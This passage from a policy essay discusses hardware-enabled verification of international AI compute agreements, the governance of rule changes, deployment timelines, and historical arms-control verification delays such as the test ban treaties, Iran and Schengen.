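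Manufacturers have used such enclosures for decades to protect small processors that handle encryption keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four products held the highest rating under the main US certification standard. Nobody had publicly defeated any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably get past the best enclosures available.

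An AI chip is also much harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure wall. Enclosing a whole rack could make this easier, but a larger enclosure is more likely to contain something that needs repair, and a single breach would expose every chip inside.

### Who must consent to a new rule

FlexHEG chips could be limited to verification, reporting on a member's work but never stopping it, or they could also enforce rules. Ansari describes a design that would cut a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its license expired. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 80 years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses another option, limiting how many chips an owner can connect. Such a limit may become less useful, since companies have already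 trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents.

The members would need to change the rules as AI advanced. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers. Every chip would contain their public keys and accept new rules only if all of them had signed. Each version of the rules would expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one. If the approvers couldn't agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the current version.

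Requiring unanimity protects each approver from the others, but it lets the government that wants the loosest rules decide how strict they can be. Letting a majority extend the old rules prevents one government from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But with three approvers, two could still withhold an extension until the third gave them what they wanted. An approver might also secretly sign an extension for its own data centers after agreeing to stricter rules for everyone else. The paper suggests ways to prevent this but leaves the details for further research.

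The project could use a supermajority vote instead. But if Forethought's voting rule governed chips, the founders could change the capabilities of a later member's data centers without that member's consent. In that case, an applicant should ask for a veto over new restrictions, or accept only chips that report on their use but don't enforce restrictions.

Chips that only report, without enforcing rules, may also make the agreement more stable. If one side breaks the rules, the other can respond immediately because its own chips don't restrict it. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that secretly found a way around them could race ahead while everyone else's chips remained limited. The paper therefore treats verification as the safer basis for most agreements. Enforcement has an advantage where a violation could do irreversible damage within hours, a scenario the paper described as not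 very plausible when it was published in 2025.

### The objection about power

Whoever controls a feature that can stop a forbidden training run could also use it to stop a political opponent's research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists remote deactivation among its options for verifying how chips are used. The treaty's executive council could disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Ansari considers this concentration of authority the main obstacle to remote disabling, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them.

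Supporters reply that the alternatives may be worse. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, argue that governments must now choose between intrusive oversight and none, and that private checks inside the hardware would let them avoid that choice. *International Security Applications* adds that the features belong only in specialized AI chips, not in people's phones, and that disabling a chip could require the agreement of several states. A chip could also keep basic permissions that no vote could remove, such as permission to run small jobs or models that the approvers had already judged safe.

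These replies are strongest for chips that only report. The owner of such a chip can see what it discloses and can refuse, though an owner who refuses may lose privileges. The replies are less convincing for chips that enforce rules. Dalrymple originally proposed that the rules would prevent later governments from adding surveillance, so that owners would never have to report anything. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple later concluded that this was probably infeasible in early versions. The basic permissions would also be difficult to build at first. In the meantime, protection would depend on the voting rules and on governments keeping their word.

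Baker and colleagues offer a compromise in which the member would issue licenses to its own chips from a few known machines. The verifier would watch those machines but could not block them. Outsiders would then learn how many chips were running, but the member would keep control of them.

### Chips from a rival's company

A government that accepts joint rules may still distrust the company that built the chip. Outsiders have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A similar weakness in a guarantee processor could leak a member's research or let the US escape rules that bind everyone else. Chip designers also usually control which software their products accept, so a member using Nvidia's chips would depend on an American company to approve updates.

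Publishing the design would help, but the members would also have to confirm that the factory followed it. *International Security Applications* proposes inspecting production lines and testing one finished device in every thousand. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance would fall to about 10% if only 100 had been altered. Random sampling is therefore better at catching preparations for a large secret training run than at catching a few sabotaged chips.

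Rivals could also build the system together. In one version, each side supplies a guarantee processor, and the device locks if the two disagree, so neither side could use a hidden function in its own processor without the other noticing. In another version, each side designs the enclosures for its rival's chips, which gives it a good reason to make them strong. The paper treats a rise in cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price as tolerable, which would add $500 million to a $10 billion order of chips.

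A verification scheme that works only on Nvidia's products leaves out chips from Huawei and other non-US designers, and buyers could switch to those chips. Confidential computing isn't exclusively American, since Huawei is among the companies that have developed or announced it. But two companies' security features can differ so much that a verifier would have to study each from scratch. An open design that both companies could use would avoid some of this work. The members would still need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips, just as China would want access to the ones that make Nvidia's.

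### Prototypes and money in 2026

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete FlexHEG system. In April 2026, Ansari classed FlexHEG and on-chip operation counting as plausible technologies without working prototypes. Ansari also found no prototype for requiring several governments to approve a training run. Researchers have built smaller pieces, including a device that measures an AI chip's power use from outside. TamperSec says in a job advertisement that it is developing secure enclosures for AI hardware.

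Philanthropists have paid for much of the early work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round for flexHEGs, with money from Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. The Longterm Wiki lists $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for prototypes at the company Saturn Data. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, a broader call for projects, has closed.

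Governments are spending more on related problems. ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned the FlexHEG reports, now has a program worth nearly £50 million. But ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the program's purpose as helping AI agents coordinate securely, and its stated aims do not include FlexHEG chips. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a project led by Northrop Grumman, a weapons manufacturer, to combine Nvidia's chips with stronger security hardware. The project may produce useful engineering, but China would be unlikely to accept the result as neutral.

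Regulation could increase demand for built-in security features. A law such as the Chip Security Act would push companies toward better location checks, but a joint project needs much more than location checks. The design period doesn't really begin until a major chip designer commits to the work.

### How long new chips would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading AI chips would take one to four years. They note that some sources say a major change to an Nvidia design takes three years. An Epoch AI analysis they use suggests that chips remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. Adding this to the one to four years gives a delay of 3.7 to 7.9 years. An older estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to become widespread, or 5.5 to eight years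 in all.

If a leading designer started in January 2027, it would finish between September 2030 and late 2034 under the first estimate, and between mid-2032 and the start of 2035 under the second. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies plan to build before 2030. Without a working prototype in 2026, that goal is no longer realistic.

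The rate at which companies install chips determines much of the delay. If the world's stock grows by a factor of *r* each year, every new chip has the feature and nobody retires an old one, then the share with the feature after *t* years is

1 − 1/*r*^*t*.

The table measures time from the end of the design period. Its growth rates are illustrative, and the last column assumes that a fifth of new chips come from companies outside the scheme.

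| Years after the first secure chips | Stock doubles yearly | Stock grows by half yearly | Stock doubles, but a fifth of new chips lack the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 56% | 60% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 70% | 70% |

If design takes three years and the stock of chips doubles every year, 87.5% of chips would have the security features six years after work began. But older chips remain in use, and companies will add many more chips without the features during the design period. A cheat needs only a few of these, since about 0.5% of today's frontier chips would be enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year.

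*International Security Applications* argues that whoever has the most new chips will build the world's best models, so a scheme can govern those models even if old chips escape it. That is a reasonable defense of a rule about the most advanced models. The argument is weaker for a fixed danger, such as a model that can help design a biological weapon, because each year better algorithms bring that capability within reach of older chips. The project would need to register the older chips and monitor them with taps and guards for as long as they could still do serious harm.

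A firmware update could add basic licensing to existing chips if their manufacturers agreed to sign it. Engineers could also replace a server's network card with one that acts as a guarantee processor, since all data passing between servers goes through that card. Both options would be quicker than redesigning the AI chip but usually easier to defeat.

Waiting could make security features harder to deploy widely. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips, which made it easier to imagine adding the same feature to nearly all of those chips. Ansari warns that production may become less concentrated over roughly the same years that the technology takes to mature.

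### What secure chips could open

The clearest gain would be that a member could keep large numbers of chips on its own soil with little inspection. Suppose a member has 200,000 secure chips, ten times the cap that today's tools might support. To divert 20,000 of them, it would have to remove the chips or tamper with their enclosures. If tampering always left a visible sign, inspectors who checked 29 random chips twice a year would have a 95% chance on each visit of finding at least one that had been diverted. The diverted chips would need years to complete a forbidden training run, so inspectors would have several chances to catch the diversion. The certificates would cover the remaining chips, so auditors could re-run less of the member's work.

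Secure chips could also enforce limits, such as a ban on training runs above an agreed size or a license that expires if a chip leaves its declared region. A member that agreed to these limits could receive chips the project would otherwise consider too risky to export. This privilege should come later than those that require only reporting, because it depends on the enclosure resisting attack and on the members agreeing who can change the rules.

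The most ambitious use would be to give a member its own encrypted copy of a model that only approved chips could run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that this could give a state private access that the developer couldn't withdraw, while preventing the state from altering the model or passing it on. The chips would need extremely strong security, because stealing a finished model might require compromising only one of them, whereas training a large model in secret would require compromising thousands. If each attempt to open a chip's enclosure had a 1% chance of success, a state that sacrificed 300 chips would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At $30,000 a chip, that would cost $9 million, far less than training a frontier model.

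Once the state had extracted the weights, it could run them on any sufficiently powerful chip, including an old one or one from a company outside the scheme, so disabling the chip that leaked them wouldn't stop it. A readiness condition for releasing encrypted weights could therefore rely on new hardware only if its protection had survived attacks by people with a state's resources. Even then, the members would be risking a leak they couldn't undo.

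## How long earlier agreements waited for verification

Secure chips may not be widespread until the 2030s, and an applicant told to wait for them would want to know how earlier waits ended. Governments have tied commitments and privileges to verification since the 1950s. Sometimes they were waiting for a tool that hadn't been developed yet, and sometimes they kept waiting after it existed.

### The test ban that left out underground tests

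Talks on ending nuclear tests began in 1955. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the most persistent obstacle was verification, particularly of underground tests. Underground explosions shake the ground much as earthquakes do. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War proposed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land, and agreed that inspectors would still need to visit some sites to tell the two apart. American tests then showed that explosions and earthquakes were harder to distinguish than the experts had thought.

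The dispute narrowed to the number of inspections. The Soviet Union would accept at most three a year on its territory, and the United States insisted on at least seven. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, attributes the Soviet resistance to fear of spying.

The negotiators got around this obstacle by excluding underground tests. Both sides could already detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water with their own equipment, and in July 1963 they agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It entered into force that October.

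The United States and the Soviet Union could have had something like the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty sooner. The United States proposed a ban on atmospheric tests without on-site inspections in April 1959, according to a United Nations history, but the Soviet Union rejected it as inadequate. The tests whose absence both sides could verify therefore went unbanned for four more years while they sought a wider ban that they couldn't verify. A joint AI project can avoid this kind of delay by opening each privilege separately, but doing so may reduce the pressure to open the rest. The 1963 treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and with it much of the pressure for a complete ban.

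### Sixteen years for the Threshold Test Ban

In 1974, American and Soviet negotiators took five weeks to draft a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, the deputy head of the US delegation, describes the negotiations in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on July 3, 1974, but it didn't enter into force until December 11, 1990.

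The missing capability was precise measurement. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but their estimates of its size were uncertain by a factor of two, so 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some of the error arose because the hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, which made a Soviet explosion in colder rock look larger than an American one of the same size. When the US exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the formula used for Nevada tests gave 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

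To make the measurements more certain, the treaty required each country to give the other geological data and the true yields of some tests, but only after ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify because the measurements were still uncertain. The countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

Even the uncertain measurements would have made repeated cheating risky. If we treat the factor-of-two error as entirely random, a 200-kiloton test had about a 21% chance of measuring 150 or less, and three such tests had less than a 1% chance of all looking legal. Combining three independent seismic methods would have cut the uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, reported that most seismologists thought this was already achievable. It also found that Soviet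 tests were consistent with the limit, while the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

By contrast, *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, described remote seismic methods as too inaccurate for effective verification. Van der Vink also directed the congressional study, so its agreement with his later article is not independent support. Ifft, who took neither side in the technical dispute, writes that it is still unknown whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

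The evidence of political delay is stronger. President Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted a complete ban. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits and feared that ratification would lead to them. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who said that some in the government welcomed time spent on techniques that were useless for monitoring a complete ban, because it made such a ban easier to stave off.

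Both countries said they would observe the limit from 1976 anyway, so the wait did less harm than one would expect from its length. But they used the almost two years between signing and that date to test large warheads while they still could. If an AI project announces a future limit on training runs, there might be a similar rush to complete large runs before it takes effect.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

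Two nuclear explosions helped end the impasse. At their December 1987 summit, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to let each country's scientists measure a test at the other's site. The Americans wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, a method that uses an electrical cable in a hole drilled about ten meters from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the size of the explosion.

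Soviet scientists went to Nevada for the first explosion on August 17, 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, for the second on September 14. That day the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the limit. Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of method that American officials had dismissed, measured 140. CORRTEX had a claimed uncertainty of about 30%, so its reading didn't prove a violation. It also didn't show that CORRTEX was better than seismic measurement.

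The experiment still gave each side something it had lacked, its own measurement of an explosion at the other's site. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many experts doubted the value of the yields the Soviet Union reported for its own tests. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know the American physicists.

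Negotiators finished a new protocol in June 1990. It allowed CORRTEX measurements of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons and on-site inspections of tests planned to exceed 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force six months later, a little over two years after the second explosion.

Amodo cites the experiment as a model for AI verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries might develop tools that both trust. In an AI version of the experiment, each government might try to measure a training run in the other's data center. The nuclear version worked after Gorbachev had opened his country to inspection and Reagan had decided he wanted these two verification disputes settled, and the same explosions might have settled very little in 1982.

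### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

Whether the technology was ready for a complete test ban depended on how small an explosion it had to detect. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even if a country took extreme measures to hide its tests. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable complete ban a contradiction in terms, because no technology could rule out very small explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment found that monitors could readily verify a limit of 10 kilotons, but that below one or two kilotons a country might muffle a test in an underground cavity and pass it off as a mining blast. It added that a complete ban could still be worth having if its benefits outweighed the risk of undetected tests.

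The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It contains something close to a readiness condition, since its verification system must be able to verify compliance when the treaty enters into force. Engineers have largely met that requirement, completing about nine-tenths of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017.

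But the treaty also requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, when opponents doubted the verification and the reliability of weapons that the country could no longer test. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The holdouts are also delaying part of the verification, because on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

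Requiring so many ratifications makes failure likely even when most countries are willing. If each of the 44 independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 10%. A joint project whose members must all agree that a tool is ready would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A verification tool can work perfectly and still be unacceptable to the country it monitors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state might build weapons and another monitors it. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter secret cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by using the information in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the deal.

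These two requirements set a minimum and a maximum for openness. Suppose inspectors need to examine half the jobs in a data center to deter a forbidden training run, but the owner can safely show them only a fifth because the rest would expose military work. No level of inspection would satisfy both sides. If a new device lets inspectors check a job without learning what it is for, the owner may be able to let them check every job.

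Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. To confirm this, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the agency that protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his obstruction of inspections as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A joint AI project that counts refusal of an inspection against an applicant could make the same mistake, so it should ask what else the inspection would expose.

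The trade-off can also ease. In talks on intermediate-range missiles between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its factories. In the second round, the negotiators limited inspections at missile factories to a single site and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership also concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

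Satellites let each side count the other's large missiles without visiting. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why the first strategic arms agreements succeeded in 1972 after a similar proposal had failed in 1964.

The Threshold Test Ban fits their theory less well. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union exposed few military secrets, yet ratification took 16 years. In the model, both sides prefer to avoid the cost of arming, whereas the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to continue testing. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

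### Biological weapons: a ban that didn't wait

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975 without any inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the program until 1992.

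In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. Verification was very difficult because a laboratory can use much the same equipment to grow a pathogen for a vaccine or a weapon, and can destroy the evidence quickly. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft was both too weak to deter cheating and too revealing to be safe.

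Supporters of the protocol answered that imperfect checks would have been better than none. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors. Any plan to accept promises now and add verification later runs the same risk, because members may feel less urgency about checking a commitment once it is in force. But if the ban had depended on a working inspection system, there might still be no ban, and many countries have probably kept their promise without inspections.

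### Iran: a finding or a date

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used verification conditions in two ways. In the first stage, Iran had to remove centrifuges and take other listed steps before most nuclear sanctions were lifted. International inspectors confirmed that it had done so on January 16, 2016, six months after the agreement. The task was clear, the inspectors had the tools they needed, and all the governments wanted the result.

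The next stage depended on a much broader finding, that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Inspectors can take many years to reach such a conclusion, which involves judgment about what they haven't seen. Coe and Vaynman point out that the deal provided thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The negotiators therefore agreed that the stage would begin on October 18, 2023, eight years after the deal was formally adopted, or when the inspectors made their finding, whichever came first. The European Union was then to lift further sanctions, and Iran was to seek ratification of stronger inspection rules.

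The Iran nuclear deal included a dated default, a clause setting out what would happen on a fixed date if nobody had declared readiness. It prevented a slow finding from delaying the stage forever, but it couldn't keep the deal intact. The United States left in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits, and Iran began exceeding them a year later. When the date arrived, the European governments kept their sanctions and cited Iran's violations. United Nations sanctions returned in September 2025.

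The deal therefore shows that a date alone will not open a privilege when a government is willing to accuse the other side of a breach. We can't tell from it how the date would have worked if the parties had kept their commitments.

### Bulgaria and Romania at the Schengen border

The Schengen area is a group of European countries that have ended routine checks at their shared borders. Bulgaria and Romania joined the European Union in 2007, but they had to pass an evaluation of matters such as border control, police cooperation and data systems before they could enter the Schengen area. EU governments agreed in June 2011 that both countries had met the technical conditions.

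Admission to the Schengen Area also required a unanimous vote. The Netherlands and Finland blocked Bulgaria and Romania in September 2011, citing corruption and organized crime. Austria blocked both candidates in December 2022 over irregular migration. Checks at their air and sea borders ended in March 2024 and at land borders on January 1, 2025, thirteen and a half years after the positive evaluation.

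The opponents had a serious argument, since good equipment is little use if smugglers can bribe the guards. But if corruption mattered that much, the evaluation should have covered it, so that the applicants knew what standard they had to meet. The privilege was also fairly easy to withdraw, because Schengen members can temporarily restore border checks. This case is the closest to an AI project in which the engineers declare a tool ready and a founding member refuses for another reason.

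### Nuclear help for India

India's case shows what can happen when suppliers don't wait for verification. In 1956, Canada agreed to provide a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors would check. The reactor started in 1960, and American training and published methods helped India build a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

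In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. According to Ifft, the test added urgency to the Threshold Test Ban talks, which had begun in Moscow days earlier. India called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. The agreement had lacked both inspectors and a clear definition of "peaceful," and even excellent monitoring could not have settled what the word meant.

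The suppliers wouldn't have had to wait long for better checks. The IAEA adopted its first inspection rules for reactors in 1961, five years after the Canadian agreement, and its rules for inspecting a country's whole nuclear program in 1971. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation after the test but couldn't recover what it had already given, and the CIRUS reactor ran until 2010.

India had capable scientists and later built a larger reactor of its own, so it might eventually have made a bomb without help, but the assistance probably brought the test forward by some years. This is the closest parallel among the seven cases to sharing model weights or training methods.

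### Technology or politics

One way to separate the two causes of delay is to ask whether a perfect verification tool, one that caught every violation and revealed nothing else, would have ended the wait.

| Case | Wait | Technology still missing | Would a perfect tool have ended the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground tests left out in 1963 | No complete ban in force yet | A way to identify small explosions without visits | Perhaps, while inspections were the main dispute |
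| Threshold Test Ban | 16 years | Trusted measurements at Soviet test sites | It might have shortened it, but some US officials wanted delay |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 30 years so far | Detection of very small, muffled tests | Unlikely |
| Biological weapons protocol | Six years of talks, then collapse | Checks that separate weapons work from ordinary biology | Perhaps, since it would have met both US objections |
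| Second stage of the Iran deal | Eight years, then sanctions stayed | Confidence about undeclared activity | Unlikely after the US left |
| Schengen membership | 13½ years after approval | None | No |
| Nuclear help for India | None | Inspection rules for reactors, until 1961 | The suppliers didn't wait |

The answers are judgments about events that didn't happen, and only the Schengen case is easy to judge. But in several cases the obstacle changed over time. In 1963, seismologists had trouble identifying small underground explosions. By the late 1990s they had much better tools, and what remained was mostly the reluctance of some governments to give up the option of testing.

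AI verification could follow the same path. Nobody can yet check a large training run at a rival's data center well enough for a treaty, so the early delays would have a real technical cause. Later, if the tools worked fairly well and some members still called them inadequate, it would be harder to judge whether the cause was still technical.

A government that turns down evidence it has asked for is a useful warning sign. Van der Vink and Paine write that in 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, the US decided that its technology controls prevented it from supplying the equipment. Those controls had a genuine reason, but as a result American officials kept doubting a method while passing up data that could have tested it.

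### What seven cases can support

In the Schengen case, applicants waited more than a decade after passing a technical evaluation, and in the India case, a supplier lost control of what it had shared. These single examples show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur.

The seven cases are a poor sample for estimating how often politics delays agreements. They are well known partly because something went wrong, and historians write less about agreements that opened a privilege on schedule. Three of the cases concern nuclear testing and involve the same rival governments, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Even if all seven were independent, randomly chosen and delayed mainly by politics, the true share of politically delayed agreements could plausibly be as low as 65%. In fact, the causes were mixed, and one case involved no wait.

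Coe and Vaynman's evidence is broader and includes arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their share of spending makes these cases important, but they may not be typical, and agreements to limit weapons differ from agreements to share a valuable technology.

AI also differs from all of these cases in ways that could make the wait longer or shorter. A 150-kiloton explosion was as easy to detect in 1990 as in 1974, while dangerous models keep getting easier to train in secret. But the wait could be shorter because much of the equipment involved is ordinary commercial hardware, which companies can test without a nuclear explosion. The earlier agreements are a good reason for a joint project to plan for political delay, but they aren't a basis for estimating how many years an applicant should expect to wait.

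## Who declares a technology ready, and how to avoid indefinite delay

Bulgaria and Romania waited more than a decade to join the Schengen area after passing their technical evaluation, because the governments that accepted the result could still vote against them. A joint AI project can make such a delay less likely by deciding, before anyone applies, what evidence will show that a verification tool is ready and who will judge it.

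### Evidence that a tool works

The hypothetical import rule from earlier requires at least an 80% chance of detecting within 60 days that 5,000 chips have been removed. Testers could check this by staging removals without warning the inspectors and counting how many the inspectors notice. If the true detection probability were below 80%, the inspectors would have less than a 5% chance of noticing 14 removals in a row. A perfect score in 14 trials would be good evidence that the method meets the rule. If the inspectors missed one removal, they would need 22 trials in total, with no other misses. A 95% standard would take 59 trials without a miss.

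Fourteen 60-day trials would take more than two years if the testers ran them one after another, and 59 would take almost ten. The testers would need to run trials at several sites at once, so the project should say in advance who will provide the sites. False alarms need a separate test, because a tool that always raises an alarm would catch every cheat. To show that the false alarm rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 trials in which no one cheats and the tool raises no alarm.

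The project should publish the test plan, including the number of trials and the pass mark, before the trials begin. Otherwise a founder who dislikes the result could ask for one more test, and a developer could leave out the trials that went badly.

Staged violations test a tool only against tricks the testers think of. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a contest to produce more inventive tricks. Each team would run real AI work on its own small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others, such as a promise not to train new models. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved another team had broken one. Experts would also review each design on paper for attacks that contestants are unlikely to try, such as blackmailing an employee or tampering with hardware before delivery.

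IFP concedes that no contest could match the attacks a powerful state's intelligence services might attempt. A state may always know of an attack that no tester has tried, so a finding of readiness should expire after a fixed period, and it should be possible for it to be suspended sooner if someone discovers a serious flaw.

Small trials also miss problems that appear only at scale. IFP's contest clusters would use less than a megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. If a fault affects one chip in 10,000 each day, operators would see it about once every ten days with 1,000 chips and ten times a day with 100,000. Inspectors who could investigate every fault in the trial might be overwhelmed at the larger site. The last test should therefore take place in a full-size data center doing ordinary work.

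### Judges with something to gain

Founders and applicants may want different decisions even when they agree about the test results. Let *q* be the chance that the tool really works. Let *B* be what a government gains if the privilege opens and the tool works, and *C* what it loses if the privilege opens and the tool fails. Opening the privilege is in that government's interest when

*q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

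To take illustrative values, a founder with *B* = 1 and *C* = 9 would want to be 90% sure before approving a technology, while an applicant with *B* = 9 and *C* = 1 would accept 10%. The two governments could disagree this much even if both were honest. But a founder that loses influence whenever a new member joins may have a *B* below zero, in which case no evidence would make approval worthwhile. Companies that sell chips or verification equipment profit from early approval, so they may side with applicants.

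The members could vote on whether a technology is ready, but the result would depend heavily on the voting rule. If each of nine founders independently approves with 90% probability, all nine approve only 39% of the time, while at least six, a two-thirds majority, approve 99% of the time. If one founder has a reason to stall and its chance of approving drops to 20%, all nine approve 9% of the time and at least six approve 97% of the time. In practice, allies often vote together, which makes both unanimous approval and unanimous refusal more likely. Under Forethought's rules, the US could block the decision even if the other eight founders agreed.

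Another option is to let experts decide unless governments object. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a version of this in its plan to halt the development of superintelligence. If waiting would create a security risk, the plan's technical body could change the limits on training at once. The change would stand for 30 days unless a council of leading governments objected.

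MIRI's rule is for emergencies, but a joint project could use a similar one to open privileges. If experts found that a verification tool was ready, their finding could take effect after 30 days unless two-thirds of the founders rejected it. If each founder independently had a 10% chance of objecting, the chance of reaching the six objections needed to reject the finding would be less than one in 10,000. But founders might refuse to join a project that could overrule them on a matter of national security.

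### How long the wait could last

Suppose a capability has a 25% chance of becoming ready each year. The average wait is four years, but the capability has a 10% chance of still not being ready after eight. If a privilege depends on three such capabilities, and engineers can start on each only after finishing the one before, the average wait is twelve years, and the applicant has a 9% chance of still waiting after twenty.

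The wait depends heavily on how the project writes the condition. The average wait falls to about seven years if engineers can work on all three capabilities at once, and to 1.7 years if any one of the three would be enough. The project should therefore write the condition in terms of the result it needs, such as a 95% chance of detecting a secret training job, and accept any technology that achieves it.

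Nobody knows the yearly probability that the capability becomes ready, and it won't stay the same. It could rise as engineers learn more, or fall because AI progress makes the task harder. If it starts at 25% and drops by a fifth each year, to 20%, then 16%, and so on, there is about a 26% chance that the capability is never ready.

The standard could rise quickly. IFP reports that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If that continued for four years, the average wait in the simple model, a member would need only 10^23 FLOP to train a model that takes 10^27 today. Ten H100s could then do in nine or ten months what now takes 100,000 of them the same time. This pace may not last, but even slower progress would eventually defeat any check designed to find large clusters.

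The standard for a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons, has to rise. The project can discourage founders from abusing the rising standard by requiring existing members to meet every new standard it sets for applicants.

### A rough deal now or a reliable one later

Supporters of an interim deal doubt that governments will have time to wait for better verification tools. They expect leaders to take superintelligence seriously only in a crisis, which might resemble the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis more than the years of talks behind a nuclear treaty. In one version of the plan, the US and China would take two to four weeks to agree on limits on the few data centers capable of the most dangerous work. They would check each other's compliance using inspectors, satellites, spies and export records, all methods their security agencies already understand.

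This first deal would provide about three months, during which a crash program with far more money and perhaps hundreds of times as many people as the field has now would develop tools for a lasting agreement. On this view, today's small group of researchers should concentrate on tools usable at short notice and leave elaborate chip features until that funding is available.

One argument for building better verification tools before making a deal is that the existing ones are weak. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them. Amodo argues that verification technology would let the US and China slow down without naively trusting each other. IFP notes that governments often would not enter a nuclear arms control agreement unless they could verify it. It thinks a reliable AI deal today would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centers, which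 could turn an effort to "pace" AI into a halt. IFP doesn't rule out an early deal, though, and wants intelligence agencies to prepare for one.

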